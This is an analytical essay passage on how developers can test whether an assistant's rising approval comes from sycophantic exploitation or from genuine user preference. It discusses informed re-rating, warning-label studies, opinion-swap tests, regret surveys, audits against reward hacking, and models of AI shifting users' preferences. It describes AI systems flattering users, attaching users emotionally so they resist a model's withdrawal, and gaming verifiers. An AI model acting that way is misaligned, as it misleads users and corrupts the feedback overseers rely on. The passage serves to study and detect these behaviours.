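The personal bonds are the hardest part to interpret. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can influence them so strongly that they oppose its withdrawal, which would make the attachment a safety problem. If so, exploitation partly caused the protests against GPT-4o's withdrawal, but a user who had found real comfort in the model would have protested just as strongly.

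## What further evidence can separate the explanations, and how strongly?

To choose between the explanations, a developer needs an observation that is more probable under one of them than under the other. The strength of such evidence is its *likelihood ratio*:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{exploitation})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{preference})}$$

A likelihood ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of exploitation by ten, and a ratio below 1 favours preference. Further approval ratings have a ratio of exactly 1, because both explanations predict the same ratings. If a developer is 60% confident in the preference explanation, the odds of exploitation are 40 to 60. Evidence with a ratio of 10 raises those odds to 400 to 60, or about 87% confidence in exploitation.

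### Asking the same people again, with the facts

*Informed re-rating* means asking a user to judge the same answer again after giving them facts, tools, time or expert help. The developer picks approved answers at random, has somebody check them for faults and omissions, shows each user the findings and asks whether they still approve. The novelist, for instance, would get a reader's note about the middle third of his novel.

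Suppose the company in the running example does this for 50 approvals from a large log with the same proportions, and users withdraw seven. Some people would change their minds on any other day without learning anything. If this ordinary inconsistency affects 5% of approvals, each approval has a 5% chance of withdrawal under the preference explanation. Under the exploitation explanation the chance is 12 in 76, or about 16%. The ratio for seven withdrawals and 43 surviving approvals is

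$$\left(\frac{12/76}{0.05}\right)^{7}\left(\frac{64/76}{0.95}\right)^{43} \approx 17.5$$

Each withdrawn approval roughly triples the odds of exploitation, and each approval that is not withdrawn lowers them by about 11%. The developer's estimate of the probability of exploitation rises from 40% to 92%.

But the result depends heavily on the assumed 5%. The calculation also treats the other 64 approvals under exploitation as perfectly stable. If those users are as inconsistent as everybody else, the chance of withdrawal under exploitation is 20%, and the ratio drops to 10.

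| Approvals that users would withdraw without new facts | Ratio if this happens only under preference | Ratio if it happens under both explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 2,800 | about 2,400 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 10 |
| 8% | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 0.3 |

With 10% inconsistency, the same seven withdrawals provide almost no evidence or even favour the preference explanation. A developer should therefore measure the inconsistency by asking a second random group to rate their answers again without any new facts. The message to that group should be similar in length and tone to the first group's, because a list of faults followed by "do you still approve?" encourages people to withdraw their approval.

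The ratio also compares only two explanations, and the truth may lie between them. With 5% inconsistency, the best estimate from the 50 re-ratings is that about 69 of the 76 approvals would last, one fewer than the 70 before the update. The 95% range is roughly 59 to 74, so the developer has good evidence against the pure preference explanation but still doesn't know whether the update did harm. About 1,200 re-ratings would narrow the range to plus or minus 1.5 points. The developer should also re-rate some thumbs-down to catch mistaken rejections.

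Liang and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 200 people. The participants used a shopping chatbot trained on ratings that simulated customers gave either immediately or after an outcome. Each participant received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

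| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly identical, but their second ratings differ by more than a point. If asking people twice had lowered their ratings, both chatbots would have lost points, so the outcomes almost certainly caused the drop.

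This was an easy case because the researchers had given every shopper a requirement and knew which fact would matter. The novelist has no assigned requirement, so whoever prepares his re-rating has to decide what to tell him. After reading a long enough list of a book's faults, he might withdraw a thumbs-up he would have kept after a fair summary, so the note he receives should also include what the assistant got right.

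### Telling users how the assistant behaves

Checking individual answers takes a lot of work. An easier test is to tell users how the assistant generally behaves and then ask whether they still approve. If the model was exploiting them, we should expect many to withdraw their approval, because they had taken the praise as information. If they wanted encouragement and knew that was all the praise was, the news should make little difference.

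*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* comes close to this test. Its 2,610 participants talked to a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict, and the model was instructed to see their actions as justified. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI. A third group read that it might agree with them "even when you are wrong", and a fourth also read that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

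The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and willingness to use it again by 0.11 to 0.15. The longer warning also lowered the rated quality of its answers by 0.14.

These effects are small, but the running example also concerns only a few points. Suppose that users' opinions follow a bell curve and that the 76% above some threshold click thumbs-up. A downward shift of 0.15 standard deviations would cut approval to about 71%. Cutting it to 64%, as the exploitation explanation predicts, would take a shift of about 0.35. The labels therefore produced a little under half the shift expected under full exploitation, and this rough comparison suggests a mixed case. However, a general warning doesn't identify which of a user's own answers was wrong, so better information might have had a larger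 effect.

None of the labels measurably changed how understood and cared for people felt. That favours the preference explanation for this part of the experience, since users still valued it after learning how the chatbot behaved. But the labels also didn't reliably reduce people's belief that they had been in the right, though the confidence intervals for both explicit warnings allow a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. A user may therefore keep approving after a warning because they still believe what the assistant told them. So although withdrawn approval after disclosure is good evidence of exploitation, continued approval is weaker evidence of preference.

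The experiment compared separate groups, so it can't show which individuals would have withdrawn their approval. At the end, the researchers told every participant that they had assigned the chatbot its stance and that its support was not an actual judgement. If the researchers had then asked for the same ratings again, they could have compared each person's ratings before and after that message with almost no extra work.

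### Changing only the user's opinion

In an *opinion-swap test*, a researcher submits the same piece of work twice and changes only what the user claims to think of it. The novelist's chapter might go in once with "I'm really proud of this" and once with "I think this is weak". If the assistant praises the chapter in the first case and criticises it in the second, its verdict depends on the writer's stated opinion and is weak evidence of the chapter's quality. A developer can run thousands of these tests overnight without users or a literary expert.

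If a model changes its verdict to match the user's opinion, that is strong evidence that it panders, but it doesn't show whether users mind. Exploitation and genuine preference both start from an update that made the assistant more agreeable, so both predict the change, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The same is true of OpenAI's sycophancy scores and the test that retells a quarrel from the other side. A verdict that stays the same is more informative, because it shows that the model is at least not winning approval by echoing the user's opinion.

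Even as a test of pandering, an opinion swap can mislead. Somebody who says "I hate how gloomy the ending is" has revealed what they were aiming for, and a good editor would take that into account. The warmth of a response may also change for good reasons while its verdict stays the same. Models give different answers to identical prompts, so the researcher has to run each version several times to see how much the verdict varies by chance.

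Tests that apply pressure later in a conversation have a similar problem. Pulipaka and colleagues illustrate it with their example of the team leader who suspects a colleague over the missed deadline. If he only adds "I need you to take my side", the assistant should keep saying that nobody has shown the colleague acted deliberately. If he produces a verified message in which the colleague admits to withholding work, it should change its view. They criticise an earlier benchmark, SycEval, for counting any change of answer after a rebuttal as sycophancy, which would penalise a model for accepting good evidence.

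An opinion swap is much more useful when the developer shows the result to the user. A novelist who reads both verdicts on his chapter can see that he would have received criticism instead of praise if he had sounded less proud. If he then withdraws his thumbs-up, he probably took the praise as information about the chapter. If he keeps it, he does so with more specific knowledge than a warning label would give him.

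### Waiting for the consequences

Users sometimes discover the facts without help, like the people who told Claude they regretted sending its messages. The exploitation explanation predicts more of this regret. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), a paper on recommender systems, describes a way to collect such judgements. A company shows users a summary of their recommendations and usage from the past month, gives them time to reflect, and asks how happy they are with it or how well it matches their goals. Technology companies have used versions of this idea, called "the regret test".

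*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension meant to question people soon after they act on a chatbot's answer. The extension asks for a rating after a conversation and then looks for a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. When it finds one, it asks whether the conversation influenced the decision and whether the user would now rate it differently. Eight people used the extension for two weeks and gave second ratings for 71 of 182 conversations. Their trust ratings changed (p = 0.045), mostly downwards, and they said this was because they had checked other sources or reconsidered their options.

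The direction of the change fits exploitation, but the likelihood ratio can't be large. Participants rated six qualities, including clarity and accuracy. If nothing had changed, six independent tests would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The study also had no group that gave second ratings without a triggering event, so it can't separate the effect of consequences from ordinary inconsistency in people's ratings.

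Luck makes individual outcomes hard to interpret. A sensible apology, for instance, may start another argument. A developer can account for luck by randomly assigning users to two versions of the assistant and comparing how often each group later regrets an answer. Good and bad luck should be about equally common in both groups, so a large enough difference in regret suggests that the answers caused it.

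Late surveys also miss people who have stopped using the assistant. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) calculates that if 60% of users are satisfied and dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to return, a survey of active users would show 68% satisfaction. That eight-point error is larger than the rise in the running example, so the developer should try to survey the people who left as well.

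### When approval rises and an independent standard does not

Developers can also track a separate measure of quality while they train on approval. If approval rises while that measure stalls or falls, something other than the quality it measures is raising approval. Wen and colleagues found this pattern when they used an answer key as the measure, but they used truncated texts, which makes the result hard to generalise.

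Liang and colleagues also checked whether higher ratings went with better purchases. They found a significant correlation for the chatbot trained on ratings given after an outcome (p = 0.0005), but not for the one trained on immediate ratings (p = 0.47), so customer satisfaction with the second chatbot was not a reliable sign of a good purchase. A developer who has outcomes for only some answers can run this check on those answers.

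A stalled measure is stronger evidence of exploitation when it covers what users want. Suppose, using invented figures, that the measure would stall 80% of the time under exploitation. For a shopping adviser, where nearly everyone wants a product that meets their needs, it might stall only 5% of the time under genuine preference, making a stall 16 times as likely under exploitation. For a companion, where extra warmth can please people without making any answer more accurate, it might stall 60% of the time under genuine preference, making a stall only 1.3 times as likely under exploitation. Meta's training on hearts, which gained most in role-play and companionship, was closer to the companion case.

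### How a limited number of checks can correct training

Independent checks can also help a developer fix the assistant. Moya and colleagues proved that a training record can't expose the wrong answers that an automatic verifier accepts. They also show that an *audit*, which reveals whether an accepted answer is correct, rules out every possible world in which that answer has the opposite label. A single proven error is enough to rule out the world in which all accepted answers are correct.

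Their correction uses audits to push training away from errors. Let *p* be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer. It is the sum of $p_G$, the probability of a correct answer, and $p_H$, the probability of an accepted error. Ordinary training changes the model's parameters in the direction *g* that raises *p* fastest. The correction adds

$$u = -\lambda\,P_\perp \nabla p_H$$

Here $\nabla p_H$ is the direction in which errors grow fastest, *λ* is the strength of the push, and $P_\perp$ removes the part of the push along *g*. The push therefore doesn't change how fast acceptance is growing at that moment. Since acceptance is the sum of correct answers and errors, the push must add as much to correct answers as it takes away from errors.

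Theorem 5.1 states that if the push outweighs training's own pull towards errors, errors become rarer and correct answers more common. The theorem also limits *q*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, after training for a time *t*:

$$q(t) \le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,q(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\big(1-e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\big)$$

*D* is an upper limit on the pull towards errors, and *κ* measures how effective the push away from them is. With *D* = 0.4 and *λκ* = 1, if half of the accepted answers are wrong at the start, the upper limit on the share that are wrong falls from 50% towards 10%. More errors remain when the pull is stronger or the push is weaker.

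The theorem assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the model might produce, which no company could achieve. It also assumes perfect audit labels and idealised, continuous training. The experimental results on coverage are more encouraging. In the digit-replacement task, ordinary training left only 2.2% of test answers correct. The correction raised this to 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of them. However, the prompts all encouraged the same mistake, copying a flawed hint, so auditing some copies probably helped correct the unaudited ones too.

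This shows that a limited number of independent labels can do what no amount of reward can, but flattery would be a harder case. The labels would have to come from informed re-ratings, which are slower and less reliable than an answer key, and flattering answers may not share one obvious fault. The experiments also didn't test fractions below a quarter, and a quarter of all approvals would be far too many to re-rate for a popular assistant.

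How a developer chooses which answers to audit also matters. Moya and colleagues point out that random selection lets a developer estimate the right correction from a sample, provided every accepted answer has some chance of selection. An error that had a one in four chance of being audited is counted four times, to account for similar errors that weren't audited. A company that re-rates only conversations with complaints will miss users who were misled but happy, the ones it most needs to hear from.

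### When the assistant has changed what the user wants

All these tests treat the user's considered preference as fixed. An assistant that people talk to every day for a year may change it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, propose a model for this case, which they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. It has five parts:

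$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the world, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions open to the AI system. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person might be in, where a cognitive state *θ* includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their judgement. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ gives the probability that action *a*, taken in world state *s* and cognitive state *θ*, leads to *s′* and *θ′*. $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ is the value that a person in cognitive state *θ* places on action *a* taking the world from *s* to *s′*. Standard models have one fixed reward function, but here an action can change the person's cognitive state and therefore the reward function they use to judge it.

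In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing, which counts as 0. Bob currently values each exposure at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each exposure at +100. Suppose the system shows him such content three times.

| Who judges the three exposures | Total value |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
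| Bob as he has become | +300 |

The original Bob wants the system never to show him this content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the later Bob wants it always to do so, even if he recovers. No policy is best by both standards, so the developer has to decide whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidate standards and find a serious weakness in each.

| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
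|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores earlier selves, so almost any influence can pay |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old views or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives up improvements that the system could bring, and may still reward bad influence |
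| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter their development | May allow little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Misses long-term harm, as with clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose, and influence away from that version can still pay |
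| ParetoUD | Every version, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary training on human feedback to final reward, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. An assistant can therefore earn approval by flattering people before they judge. Informed re-rating removes some of that advantage by supplying facts, but the new rating still comes from the person as they are now. Considered preference resembles a privileged reward, since it favours the informed and reflective version of the user, but it doesn't specify whether that version should be based on the user today or a year ago.

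Suppose the novelist has shown the assistant every chapter for a year. He wanted an agent at first, but now he mostly wants the pleasure of its reaction each evening. When somebody tells him about the middle third, he thinks it over and keeps his thumbs-up. If only two users in 50 withdrew their approval, that result would favour preference over exploitation by about 33 to 1 under the earlier example's assumptions. But the same two users would withdraw whether the assistant had taught its users to want flattery or they had wanted it all along, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is again 1.

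Asking what the earlier user would have wanted doesn't reliably separate exploitation from genuine preference. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet although it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves his original ambition will encourage him, and he will hate the life it leads to. People also change for the better under the influence of teachers and friends. If the system had drawn Bob to chamber music instead of conspiracy theories, many people would think it had done him a favour, although every number in the table would be the same.

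An experiment can at least show whether the assistant changed people. In the model, a system influences someone if their cognitive states develop differently than they would have without it. A developer could estimate this by asking volunteers what they want from feedback on their work, randomly keeping half of them off the assistant for several months, and then asking everyone again. If only the assistant users' wishes have changed, the developer can tell them so and ask whether they welcome the change.

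A user's dismay at the news is strong evidence against the update. Approval is harder to interpret, because the assistant may also have shaped the standards by which he judges the change. ParetoUD avoids choosing between the user's earlier and later selves by accepting only what both prefer to having no assistant. Bernheim and Rangel similarly decline to rank two options when a person's choices between them conflict. For Bob, ParetoUD rules out everything except leaving him alone. For the novelist, it might still allow an assistant that encourages him and mentions the middle third, if both his earlier self, who wanted an agent, and his later self, who enjoys the evenings, would prefer that to no assistant.
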